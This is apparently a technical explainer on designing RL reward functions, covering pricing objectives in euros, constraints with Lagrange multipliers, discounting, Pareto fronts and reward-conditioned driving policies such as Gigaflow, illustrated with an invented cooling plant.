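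The simplest collision penalty in a driving reward subtracts a fixed amount for any collision, so a low-speed scrape is penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes an alternative penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed. Some researchers use collision damage instead, which a simulator can report but which is extremely difficult to calculate on a real road. Nine of the publications in the review leave passenger comfort out of the reward.

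Knox adds a practical requirement that each measurement should have a per-step version that adds up to its value for the whole run. Energy use in kilowatt-hours meets this requirement, but peak power, which many electricity tariffs charge for, does not because it is a maximum. The engineer can instead penalize each step for any increase over the highest power so far. Those increases add up to the final peak, but the policy needs to observe the highest power so far.

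Adding more measurements does not always help. If the plant's reward penalised both degree-hours and the complaints they cause, it would count the same discomfort twice. Shi and Knox map which measurements cause which others and use the map to pick a cheap set that avoids this double counting. For an outcome that is easy to game, they also suggest using several different measurements, so that a policy would have to behave roughly as intended to game them all at once. This works only if the measurements fail in different ways.

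It helps to record what the reward leaves out. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a document that lists the metrics in the reward, the metrics kept only for oversight (tenant complaints, for the plant), and the reasons for the split. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) automates the stakeholder interview. One language model plays the stakeholder and another the facilitator, and their conversation produces a list of measurable features written as code. This may be a quick way to find forgotten objectives, but a simulated tenant's answers may not match what real tenants want.

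### Rewarding outcomes instead of methods

Knox's general rule is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." His example is a grid on which the policy should reach a goal square quickly. If every step earns −1 until the goal, the return is the negative of the travel time, so the fastest route has the highest return. If every step toward the goal earns +1 instead, a policy can collect more reward by pacing back and forth than by reaching the goal.

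For the plant, the equivalent mistake would be adding a bonus for running compressors at their most efficient load. A policy could earn it all night by cooling an empty building. The bonus is also unnecessary, because the electricity term already rewards efficiency.

Breaking the rule is sometimes justified, as when the plant's reward counts compressor starts. Starts cause wear, which is the outcome that matters, but wear takes years to show and doesn't appear in a simulated day. Shi and Knox allow a measurable cause to replace an outcome that can't be observed during training.

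A reward based only on a rare outcome, such as a collision, gives a near miss the same score as a safe drive. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore recommend also penalizing risky driving, for example based on the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction). When a law or contract prescribes the method, as traffic rules do, compliance is itself an outcome. Engineers also add shaping terms purely to speed up learning, and Knox advises keeping these terms in a separate function.

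### The plant's draft reward in euros

Money is a convenient common unit for the invented plant because two of its three attributes are easy to price. Electricity costs €0.20 per kWh. If a compressor costs €40,000 to replace and lasts about 20,000 starts, each start costs about €2.

Discomfort has no market price, so the engineer has to ask the building manager how much energy a degree-hour of it is worth. A manager who would accept one more degree-hour to save 20 kWh (€4), but not to save 5 kWh (€1), values avoiding it at between €1 and €4. The draft uses €2. Shi and Knox turn this kind of questioning into an algorithm for any number of attributes. It generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes to compare, chosen so that each answer cuts the range of possible weights roughly in half. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. The method does not allow for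 contradictory answers, which real managers may give.

The draft reward for each 15-minute step is

$$r_t = -\left(0.20\,E_t + 2\,N_t + 2\,D_t\right)$$

where $E_t$ is the electricity used in kWh, $N_t$ the number of compressor starts and $D_t$ the degree-hours outside 21 to 25 °C. An ordinary day with 600 kWh, 6 starts and 0.5 degree-hours scores

$$-(0.20 \times 600 + 2 \times 6 + 2 \times 0.5) = -(120 + 12 + 1) = -133$$

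The day costs €133. Anyone can dispute an individual price without knowing how training works. The prices still need to be tested before training to see whether they also rank very different days correctly. They cover only ordinary operation, because nights and grid requests need their own balance of prices.

Published rewards rarely have weights this easy to read. Rewards for buildings usually add a comfort penalty to an energy cost, and the ratio of the two weights sets the trade-off between them, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* explains. Designers mostly find that ratio by experiment. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Togashi of 79 studies, which found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

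A weight without a unit is also hard to interpret. In Liebeskind and colleagues' simulation of a house with a heat pump, the comfort weight mattered mainly between about 0.05 and 0.4. At low enough weights, not heating at all scored best. Above 0.4, each degree-hour of discomfort avoided took more and more energy, eventually about a hundred times as much as at the lower weights.

*Building2Building* divides temperature error and energy use by constants that depend on the building type and on how a baseline policy performs. Both terms then have a similar size in every building, so one weight can describe the same trade-off in all of them. This suits a benchmark with many buildings, but for a single plant, a reward in euros is easier to explain to the people who pay.

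### Penalties, hard limits and multipliers

With a penalty, a large enough saving always justifies a violation. This is reasonable for a slightly warm office, but not for a server room that must stay below 27 °C.

An engineer can impose a firm limit by enforcing it outside the policy. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a projection layer, which replaces the policy's action with the nearest one that a thermal model predicts will keep the room within its limits. The reward still included the comfort penalty. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Sometimes no action can meet the limit, for instance when a cold building is warming up, so the engineer also needs a fallback rule.

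Another way is to let training find the penalty. The constrained problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return without the penalty, $J_c$ is the expected total of whatever the engineer wants to limit, and $d$ is the allowance. Its Lagrangian combines them into one quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

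The policy learns to increase $\mathcal{L}$ while the multiplier $\lambda$ acts as an adjustable price. After each round of training, the algorithm updates that price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\left(\lambda_{\max},\ \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\right)\right)$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the latest estimate of $J_c$, $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda_{\max}$ is a cap. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy exceeds the allowance and falls when the policy is below it.

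Suppose the plant's compressor warranty allows an average of 6 starts a day, and the engineer replaces the €2 price with this limit. Training begins with $\lambda$ at €1 per start and $\eta$ at 0.1.

| Round | Price per start | Starts per day | Excess over 6 | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.00 | 12 | 6 | €1.60 |
| 2 | €1.60 | 9 | 3 | €1.90 |
| 3 | €1.90 | 7 | 1 | €2.00 |
| 4 | €2.00 | 6 | 0 | €2.00 |

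A limit on the average works for the warranty, because a day with 15 starts does no special harm if days with fewer starts follow. The server room needs a different kind of limit, because an average of 0.5 degree-hours a day allows 15 degree-hours on one day of a 30-day month if the other days have none, and that one day could destroy the servers.

An allowance of zero permits no violations, because violations cannot be negative and so cannot cancel out, but it can be impossible to meet. Liebeskind and colleagues tried it for room temperature. Some of their runs started outside the comfort range, so no policy could reach an average of zero. The multiplier could only rise, and in all ten training runs it ended at its cap of 100. The intended hard limit therefore became a fixed weight that depended on their choice of cap. The two kinds of policy trained this way still averaged about 7 and 13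 degree-hours of discomfort over a two-week test.

### How high a penalty has to be

A high enough penalty can have the same effect as a hard limit. The threshold is the shadow price, which is the extra cost of meeting the requirement a little more strictly. If avoiding one more degree-hour of violation takes €3 of electricity, violating the requirement is cheaper than meeting it at a penalty of €1 per degree-hour, but more expensive at €4.

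Chen and colleagues measured this in a simulated building challenge whose score weights comfort at 0.6 and energy cost and carbon at 0.2 each. They used MPC, so the results do not depend on how well a policy learns. The shadow price of comfort was about 0.15 in the units of the score, roughly a quarter of comfort's weight. In this situation a hard limit does as well as the best penalty, and nobody has to choose a weight.

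Penalties abruptly stopped protecting comfort below the threshold. On the 30 training scenarios, a penalty weight of 10,000 (in the controller's own units) came within 0.2% of the hard limit. At 3,000, energy and carbon fell by 3% but comfort losses rose sixfold, and at 1,000 the controller practically stopped maintaining comfort.

The threshold also differed between buildings. On 48 new buildings, the comfort weight of 10,000 did 3.9% worse than the hard limit on average and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, while a weight of 3,000 sacrificed comfort almost everywhere. An engineer cannot assume that a comfort weight copied from another building is high enough.

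A hard limit does not always beat a penalty, though. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of only 0.006, the best penalty beat the hard limit by 28%, because the limit traded performance on other objectives for comfort, which counted for little in the new score.

### When a run ends

Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Knox notes that adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change it either, as long as all runs have the same length.

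Engineers can use this freedom to make small savings more visible. A building's hourly cost comes mostly from its load, and the part that a controller can influence is typically ten to a thousand times smaller. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) therefore subtracts the cost that a reference controller would have incurred under the same load and weather. The best policy stays the same because the policy's actions don't affect the amount subtracted. In one of the paper's case studies, learning did not work without this step.

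If the policy can end the run early, adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which behavior earns the highest return. When every step has a negative reward, a shorter run accumulates less penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle, where the penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for crashing, so crashing may earn the highest return. Positive step rewards give the policy an incentive to put off finishing.

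Knox quotes a published driving reward of −0.01 for every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for arriving. Without discounting, a car that cannot reach its destination loses more reward by waiting than by crashing once the wait exceeds 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for waiting forever is only 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, so crashing always gives a lower return than waiting.

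The plant's simulator could cause the same problem. Suppose it stops whenever a room reaches 32 °C, above which its equations are unreliable. The draft reward is zero or negative at every step, so a policy that overheats a room by ten in the morning avoids the penalties for the rest of the day. The engineer can let the run continue until midnight even after a room reaches the limit, or penalize the early stop by at least as much as the remaining hours could have been penalized.

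Each one-day training run stops at midnight for convenience, but the real plant keeps running. If the algorithm treats midnight as a true end, it assigns zero value to everything afterward. Cool concrete at midnight then counts for nothing, and the policy has no incentive to prepare for the morning. Knox recommends adding the estimated value of the last situation whenever a run is cut off for convenience.

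### The time step and the discount

A discount factor is hard to judge by itself, so Knox converts it into the time after which a reward keeps only 10% of its value. The number of steps is

$$n_{10\%} = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln \gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 229 steps. That is 23 seconds for a car that makes ten decisions a second, so what happens a minute later has almost no influence. For the plant, with its 15-minute steps, it is about 57 hours.

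With 15-minute steps, a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ discourages cooling the building at night. A saving 16 hours later is 64 steps away and counts for 53% of its value, so each kilowatt-hour used at night would have to save almost two the next afternoon. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the same saving counts for 94%, which is a more sensible setting for the plant, although a higher discount factor can make learning less stable.

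Changing the time step also changes how quickly rewards are discounted over time. If the engineer shortens the plant's steps to 5 minutes and leaves $\gamma$ at 0.99, the horizon shrinks from 57 hours to 19. To keep the original horizon, $\gamma$ must be the cube root of 0.99, about 0.9967. Penalties charged per step change too. With €1 charged for every step with a room outside the comfort range, the total over the same period triples, while the total from a charge per degree-hour stays the same.

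Knox also distinguishes the discount that defines the task from the one an algorithm uses to learn. He advises against discounting the score of a task that ends, since people do not value outcomes that way and the total becomes harder to interpret. For that reason, the €133 for the plant's ordinary day is an undiscounted sum, though training would use a discount of 0.999.

### Comparing reward designs in practice

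Few studies vary the reward systematically while keeping the application the same. Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*, did this at the Technical University of Munich, using data from a maker of special machinery. Finished machines need floor space for installation and commissioning, and the policy had to give each order a place and a start date. The aims were short waiting times and on-time delivery.

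One study collected eight design choices from the literature, such as which indicators to include, whether rewards arrive after each decision or only at the end, and how to treat forbidden actions. Testing every combination would have required 1,728 reward functions. The study instead changed one choice at a time and tested 117, scoring each on 50 schedules of 30 orders.

| Reward | Average wait | Delivered on time |
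|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 1, 0.5 or 0 points, depending on the wait | 16.3 days | 42.7% |
| Best: the cube of one minus the scaled average wait | 12.8 days | 49.5% |
| Worst results among the examples shown | 42.3 days | 13.5% |

Stepped, linear, squared and exponential versions of the formula performed similarly. Rewards given only at the end of a run did worse, as did mixtures of immediate and final rewards. Heavy penalties for forbidden actions made the schedules much worse. Widening the reward range from 0–1 to 0–16 also made them worse. In theory, multiplying every reward by 16 cannot change which policy is best, so this last result must come from how well training worked.

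The best formula contains only waiting time, yet it also produced the best on-time delivery. That may be specific to this factory, where less waiting generally means earlier completion. Wegmann and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single case and that changing one choice at a time can miss good combinations. They also chose this formula from 117 candidates using the same benchmark orders on which they report its results, so its lead is probably somewhat overstated.

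Chen and colleagues kept the goal fixed and varied how training handled comfort. They trained policies in three versions with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The first version used the challenge's own score as its reward, with a fixed comfort penalty. The second adjusted the penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, and the third combined the fixed penalty with the projection layer. The table shows the average loss per step, in thousandths, on four scenarios not used in training.

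| Treatment of comfort | After 50,000 steps | After 400,000 | After 1.2 million | After 3 million | Comfort loss after 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 | 49.9 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 93.2 | 46.6 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Projection layer | 61.4 | 43.7 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The projection layer kept rooms comfortable from the beginning, but its energy and carbon costs rose later in training. Chen and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that this happened because training credited the action the policy proposed even when the building received a different one. The version with the multiplier learned to keep rooms comfortable more slowly but ended with the lowest loss. Only two training runs per version went beyond 400,000 steps, so the final ranking is tentative.

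The fixed penalty used a reward identical to the score, with a comfort weight about four times the shadow price. In theory, the best policy would have kept the rooms comfortable, but training did not find it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the signal was too diluted, because all zones of a building shared one reward that did not identify which zone had caused a penalty. The multiplier, by contrast, rose from 1 to between 19 and 30 within 400,000 steps, which made comfort violations stand out.

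MPC with a hard comfort limit did much better than all three policies. On the challenge's hidden test buildings, where lower scores are better, it scored 0.0119. The policies scored 0.0585 with the fixed penalty, 0.0354 with the multiplier and 0.0499 with the projection layer.

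## Making one policy serve several use cases

The cooling plant's draft reward charges €2 for every degree-hour of discomfort, which suits office hours. At night, when the building is almost empty, the manager might pay only €0.10 to avoid a degree-hour. During a grid request, the owner earns money for each kilowatt-hour the plant saves, so electricity effectively costs €1 per kWh instead of €0.20. An engineer can train for these different prices in five ways.

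### Five ways to cover several use cases

The simplest approach is one fixed weighted sum. It can cover several use cases because its prices can depend on anything the policy observes. If the penalty is €2 per degree-hour from 7:00 to 19:00 and €0.10 otherwise, a policy that observes the time learns both behaviours and how to prepare for the change. The approach fails when someone wants a different balance after training, such as when a new tenant moves in.

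Separate policies with a switch between them are easier to test and replace because each has its own reward, but their weak point is the handover. A night policy whose training runs end at 7:00 receives no reward for leaving the concrete cool, so it needs the same correction as runs cut off at midnight. Frequent switching can also cause extra compressor starts.

A single policy can serve several use cases if it takes a goal or command as an extra input. The input might name the mode ("office", "night" or "grid request") or give a target such as a power limit of 80 kW, and the reward measures how well the policy follows it. The modes share one network, so the policy has to learn how the building warms up only once. This approach suits use cases that are few and known in advance.

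With reward conditioning, the policy takes the weights of the reward terms as an input. These weights vary from run to run during training, so an operator can later set any balance within the trained range. This suits an engineer who does not yet know the right balance, but the policy has more to learn and there is more to test.

An engineer can train a set of policies that covers the trade-offs and let the people affected choose from the results. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* because it is hard to predict outcomes from reward weights. For example, doubling the reward for power output does not double the power output. A manager can choose between "€133 a day with 0.5 degree-hours" and "€115 with 3" more easily than between two weights.

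Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second combined the two aims in several ways and compared the resulting policies, some of which beat the first study's. This is one application, but it shows how an engineer who stops at the first acceptable policy can miss a better one.

### Pareto-optimality and what weighted sums miss

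A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative improves one attribute without worsening another. The Pareto front is the set of all such policies.

Suppose three policies for the invented plant earn daily scores out of 10 for comfort and for savings. One scores (10, 0), one (4, 4) and one (0, 10). All three are Pareto-optimal. With weight $w$ on comfort and $1-w$ on savings, their weighted sums are

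$$10w, \qquad 4, \qquad 10(1-w)$$

Suppose two extreme policies score (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two objectives, and a middle policy scores (4, 4). If the objectives have weights $w$ and $1 - w$, both extremes get 5 at $w = 0.5$, and any other weight lifts one of them above 5. The middle policy always gets 4, so no choice of weights selects it. If it scored (6, 6), every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Maximizing a weighted sum can only find points where the Pareto front bulges outward, and (4, 4) lies below the straight line that joins the extremes.

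Suppose the manager needs at least 3 on both attributes every day. The manager could also alternate daily between the two extreme policies.

| Plan | Average score | Does the average meet both needs? | Days that meet both needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | (10, 0) | No | 0% |
| Middle | (4, 4) | Yes | 100% |
| Savings only | (0, 10) | No | 0% |
| Alternate the extremes | (5, 5) | Yes | 0% |

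Alternating looks better than the middle policy on both averages, yet it fails one need every single day. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the list of returns for one day, with one entry per attribute, and let the utility $u$ be 1 if both needs are met and 0 otherwise. The two right-hand columns then correspond to different quantities:

$$u\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{G})\right]$$

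The left expression is the utility of the average, and the right expression is the average utility. For the alternating plan, they equal 1 and 0, respectively. They are always equal when $u$ is a weighted sum, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give an everyday example of each. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and average delay. A patient undergoes a treatment once, so a good average over many patients doesn't help if their own treatment goes badly. A third option is to apply the utility at every step and add up the results, which suits harm that happens in a moment, such as a hard collision.

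They argue that one problem can need all three, and that existing methods handle only one at a time. In their example, a monthly rota for three workers who handle toxic substances, a single day's dose, a month's total and years of exposure each cause a different kind of harm. The cooling plant is similar, because the electricity bill adds up over a month, tenants remember an uncomfortable afternoon, and a server room can overheat in minutes.

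The dent in the front therefore matters only if the owner cares about more than averages. An owner who cares only about monthly totals does better by alternating, which gives (5, 5) rather than (4, 4), and loses nothing by using a weighted sum.

If every day counts, the engineer can get the middle policy by requiring at least 3 for savings on each day and maximising comfort within that limit. A limit on the monthly average would not work, because the alternating plan satisfies it.

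Another way is to change the formula. Chebyshev scalarisation compares each policy with an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, here (10, 10), and selects the one with the smallest value of

$$\max_i\; w_i\,\lvert z_i - G_i \rvert$$

which is its largest weighted shortfall. With weights of 0.5, the extreme policies have a value of 5 and the middle one has 3, so the middle one wins.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this formula and the plain weighted sum on two small grid tasks, training one policy for each weight setting. The performance of both depended heavily on the task and the shape of its front, and training often lost good policies it had already found. The number of weight settings also grows quickly with the number of attributes. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 settings for two attributes, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

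Any non-linear formula for a whole day also requires the policy to have the day's running totals as inputs. For example, whether another half degree-hour of discomfort at 15:00 breaks the day's requirement depends on how much discomfort came before it.

### Reward conditioning in Gigaflow

The largest demonstration of reward conditioning comes from driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built a simulator called Gigaflow at Apple. One network controls up to 150 road users at a time in each simulated world, from pedestrians to trucks, and learns from what happens to all of them. The conditioning works like this:

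1. At the start of a run, the simulator draws a separate set of reward weights for each road user. The reward terms cover reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, running red lights and time taken.
2. At every step, each road user's reward is the sum of these terms under its own weights.
3. The policy receives those weights as extra inputs, along with its speed, the road and the traffic nearby. It does not see anybody else's weights.
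4. Training updates the one network from everyone's experience.
5. In use, the engineer sets the weights to fixed values.

In symbols, with $c_j$ the weight on reward term $R_j$ and $o_t$ the ordinary observation,

$$r_t = \sum_j c_j R_{j,t}, \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, c)$$

The critic also needs the reward weights as input. Without them, it could not distinguish a low return caused by bad driving from one caused by weights that penalize heavily.

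Training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and took under ten days on eight graphics processors. The traffic included cautious drivers, drivers who ran red lights and a few who drove against the flow. The policy could not tell which type each driver was, so it had to cope with all of them. Lowering the red-light weight after training made the policy more willing to run a red light to reach its goal.

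The same policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on data from any of them. For a long-run test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose weights that put safety first, and the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That figure applies to one setting, and conditions were favourable because every other road user also had safety-first weights and the simulator added less random disturbance than in training.

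A weight's effect also depends on the rest of the simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to 10 seconds or less during training because discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after a long wait. With longer lights, a car might have earned a higher return by running a red light, even with a high penalty for doing so.

### Ranges, driving styles and results in the 2026 successors

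Several groups rebuilt this approach in 2026 with open software. In *Pictura* (2026), a simulator for policies that drive from a camera-like view, most reward weights change at every reset, and each car receives its own weights as inputs. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) lists all the ranges, along with three fixed settings used as driving styles.

| Input to the policy | Sampling range | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
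|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 0 to 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for harsh manoeuvres | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Weight on lane alignment | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Extra weight on driving against the lane | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight on lane centring | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.00025 | 0.0038 | 0.0075 |
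| Preferred offset from lane centre | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty for reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.00025 | 0.0038 | 0.0075 |
| Highest speed that counts as arriving (m/s) | 3 to 30 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Distance that counts as arriving (m) | 2 to 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The simulator draws all ten values uniformly for each car in each run. Two other weights, a small reward for moving forward and a small time penalty, never change, so the policy does not need them as inputs. Distelzweig and colleagues rescale each input to between −1 and 1, since a lane weight of 0.0075 would otherwise be negligible next to a speed of 30. Conditioning enlarges the network only slightly, from 614,000 to 635,000 parameters.

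Unlike the other rows, the last two change the task itself. For example, a car that may arrive at 30 m/s has an easier goal than one that must slow to 5 m/s.

Distelzweig and colleagues then drove one car in each style among rule-based traffic. The aggressive style reached the most goals, collided most often and was the least comfortable. The cautious style reached the fewest goals, as expected, but it also collided slightly more often than the normal one. Their explanation is that hesitating in dense traffic can provoke collisions. An engineer should therefore choose a setting by its measured outcomes rather than its name.

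In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by the same recipe and chose its normal style for use. Many of its failures were timeouts, in which the car kept waiting for a gap. When a car failed, their method restored an earlier moment of the run and tried again in five styles. If a retry succeeded without harming other vehicles, and succeeded again in a second run, the method trained the normal style to imitate it. They also tried simply training the normal style to copy the aggressive one.

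The table gives the average score out of 100 on 1,000 difficult scenes, with the rate of at-fault collisions in brackets. "Halfway" means weights midway between normal and aggressive.

| Policy | Normal | Halfway | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 (3.8%) | 64.2 (4.0%) | 69.9 (4.4%) |
| Normal style copies aggressive style | 65.4 (4.5%) | 70.1 (4.6%) | 66.2 (5.1%) |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 (2.6%) | 73.6 (1.8%) | 73.6 (1.9%) |

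Changing only the inputs of the original policy changed its score by 11 points, more than CounterPlay's extra training added in the normal style. In the second row, copying the aggressive style improved the normal setting but unintentionally lowered the aggressive setting's score by almost 4 points, which is a risk when settings share a network.

A conditioned policy can also train other networks. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) trained one with random reward weights, then trained a camera-based network to copy its driving. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic benchmark, the camera network averaged 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving.

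### Weight settings that training never covered

Reward conditioning removes the need to choose weights before training, but the engineer still has to choose their ranges. Distelzweig and colleagues count this as a drawback because the design effort moves from the weights to their distribution.

The policy's behaviour is hard to predict when reward parameters fall outside the ranges used in training. If someone sets the collision penalty to 10 in a policy trained on values from 0 to 3, the policy might drive more carefully, no differently, or badly.

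Even inside the ranges, some combinations get almost no training. The cautious style above has nine of its ten inputs at the end of their ranges. If the draws are independent, the chance that each of the nine lands in the tenth of its range nearest the cautious setting is one in a billion. Training lasted 100 billion steps, or about 1.1 billion runs for individual cars if each run has 91 steps, as in *CounterPlay*. Perhaps one of those runs came that close to the cautious setting.

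The network can still behave sensibly at these settings by generalising from nearby ones, and the test results suggest that it mostly did. But limited training at these settings could be another reason the cautious style collided more than expected. A simple check would be to train again with, say, a quarter of the runs at exactly the settings meant for use.

The shape of the distribution matters too. Suppose the invented plant's comfort price varies between €0.05 and €8. With a uniform draw, only about 2% of runs have a price below €0.20, where the night setting lies. If the logarithm of the price is uniform instead, about 27% do.

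In these driving simulators, a car also keeps its weights for the whole run, whereas the plant's prices would change at 7:00 and 19:00. The CounterPlay retries are some evidence that a policy can handle a change midway through a run, since 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, but each search tried five styles and needed only one to work. It would be safer to train the plant's policy with prices that change during a run, and to give it the next price and the time until it applies so that it can prepare.

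### Tokamak control, with a reward for each configuration

Some engineers chose separate policies for good reasons. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) wrote a reward for each plasma configuration they wanted and trained a policy for it in simulation. The TCV tokamak in Lausanne holds the plasma with 19 magnetic coils, and the policy adjusted their voltages 10,000 times a second.

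They built each reward from a list of components, such as the plasma current, the position and shape of the plasma's boundary, and the points where magnetic field lines cross. Each component turned its error into a score between 0 and 1, based on one value that the engineers considered good and another that they considered bad. A formula then combined the scores. One such formula is a weighted average that leans towards the worst score:

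$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i\, e^{\alpha s_i}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha s_i}}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of component $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 with equal weights have an ordinary average of 0.63, which looks acceptable. With $\alpha = -5$ the formula gives 0.13, so a policy cannot make up for a badly wrong shape with an excellent current. Chebyshev scalarisation has a similar effect, but this formula applies it at every step.

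The policies worked on the real machine. In a basic test, the current was typically off by about 0.6% of its target and the boundary by 0.8 centimetres. Other policies produced elongated plasmas, a "snowflake" shape and, for 200 milliseconds, two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

This approach requires a new training run for each new configuration. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) reduced the time to learn a new task by a factor of three or more. They also improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and tested the new policies on TCV. Xing and colleagues' later work on EXL-50U addressed a narrower task, vertical position, for which one reward and one policy were enough.

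Separate rewards suit a tokamak because the operators choose the configuration before each discharge, which lasts seconds. A building changes use case twice a day and whenever the grid operator requests it, so a single policy that takes the use case as an input is more attractive.

### One use case that dominates training

When use cases share a network, the one that produces the largest updates can dominate training. Suppose the difference between a good and a bad office day in the plant is €30, and the difference between a good and a bad night is €3. Policy-gradient updates scale with these differences, so the updates from nights are on average a tenth as large.

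It is better to scale the updates than the rewards, by dividing the advantage (the return minus the critic's prediction) by its typical size in each use case. Multiplying all night rewards by ten would be harmless for a policy that only worked nights, but this plant keeps running into the next day. A night-time kilowatt-hour would then cost €2 and an afternoon one €0.20, so the policy would stop cooling the concrete in advance.

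To save computation, Gigaflow's training discards samples whose advantage is below 1% of the recent maximum, which removes about 80% of them. This worked well for driving because it mostly removed uneventful stretches of road. If use cases have very different reward sizes, one shared threshold would probably discard most samples from the use cases with small rewards, so each should have its own threshold.

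Differences in how often use cases occur cause the same imbalance. If the plant receives ten two-hour grid requests a year and training uses each day of the year equally often, requests make up 80 of 35,040 15-minute steps, or 0.23%. Even with electricity at five times the usual price during requests, those steps would contribute only about 1% of the training signal.

Simulating more requests gives the policy more practice at handling them, but if a third of training days contain a request, the policy also learns that requests are common and may waste electricity preparing for them. The engineer can avoid this by starting extra runs at the moment a request arrives. The policy then gets the extra practice, and the hours before a request look the same as in real life.

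More practice does not always help, though. Wei and colleagues compared CounterPlay with other methods, including one that concentrated training on scenes the policy sometimes completed and sometimes failed. That method scored 58.8 on the difficult scenes, while the same amount of ordinary extra training scored 58.7. The policy seems to have repeated its usual behaviour in these scenes, and training on them more often did not give it a better alternative.

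If balancing fails, it helps to train another policy on the weak use case alone and compare the two. If the new policy does much better on that use case, the use cases are interfering with each other and should have separate policies. If it does equally badly, the cause is more likely the reward, the observations or the difficulty of the task.

### A policy that ignores its command

A policy can score well in training while ignoring its command. This happens most easily when the command repeats something the policy can already observe. If a building's cooling policy only receives the "night" command after 19:00 in training, it can rely on the clock instead. When the operator sends "night" at noon on a public holiday, the policy may keep cooling the empty building as if it were a working day.

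Part of the training should draw the command independently of the situation, including combinations that look odd. The reward in those runs has to depend on the command, or the policy will learn to ignore it.

This is easy to test in a simulator. The engineer starts from the same situation with the same weather and random disturbances, changes only the command, and compares the results. Distelzweig and colleagues made this kind of comparison between their three styles. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a study aimed at driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, confirmed that conditioning changed behaviour as intended.

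An engineer can also check a conditioned policy by doubling every price in the plant's reward. This does not change the best behaviour, so any change in what the policy does is an error, which the engineer can measure without knowing what the best behaviour is.

### Averages that hide a failing case, and a report that shows it

An overall average can improve while one use case gets worse. Wei and colleagues tested every policy against eight kinds of traffic. A billion steps of ordinary extra training raised the average on the difficult scenes only from 58.5 to 58.7. Results improved by between 1 and 2 points in five kinds of traffic and fell by between 1.6 and 2.2 in the other three, including a replay of recorded human drivers.

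Rowe and colleagues' camera network is a starker example. It averaged about 3 points higher on HUGSIM than the same design trained on human driving, but in the most extreme scenes it scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the human-trained version.

A report with one row per use case shows these problems. The cooling plant figures below are invented. The last column gives the change in electricity use when only the command changes, from "office" to the one in that row.

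| Use case | Share of training steps | Cost per occasion, policy | Cost per occasion, current controller | Occasions that meet every requirement | Effect of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours | 49.8% | €96 | €108 | 98% | – |
| Night | 50.0% | €21 | €24 | 100% | −38% |
| Grid request | 0.2% | €34 | €31 | 55% | −2% |

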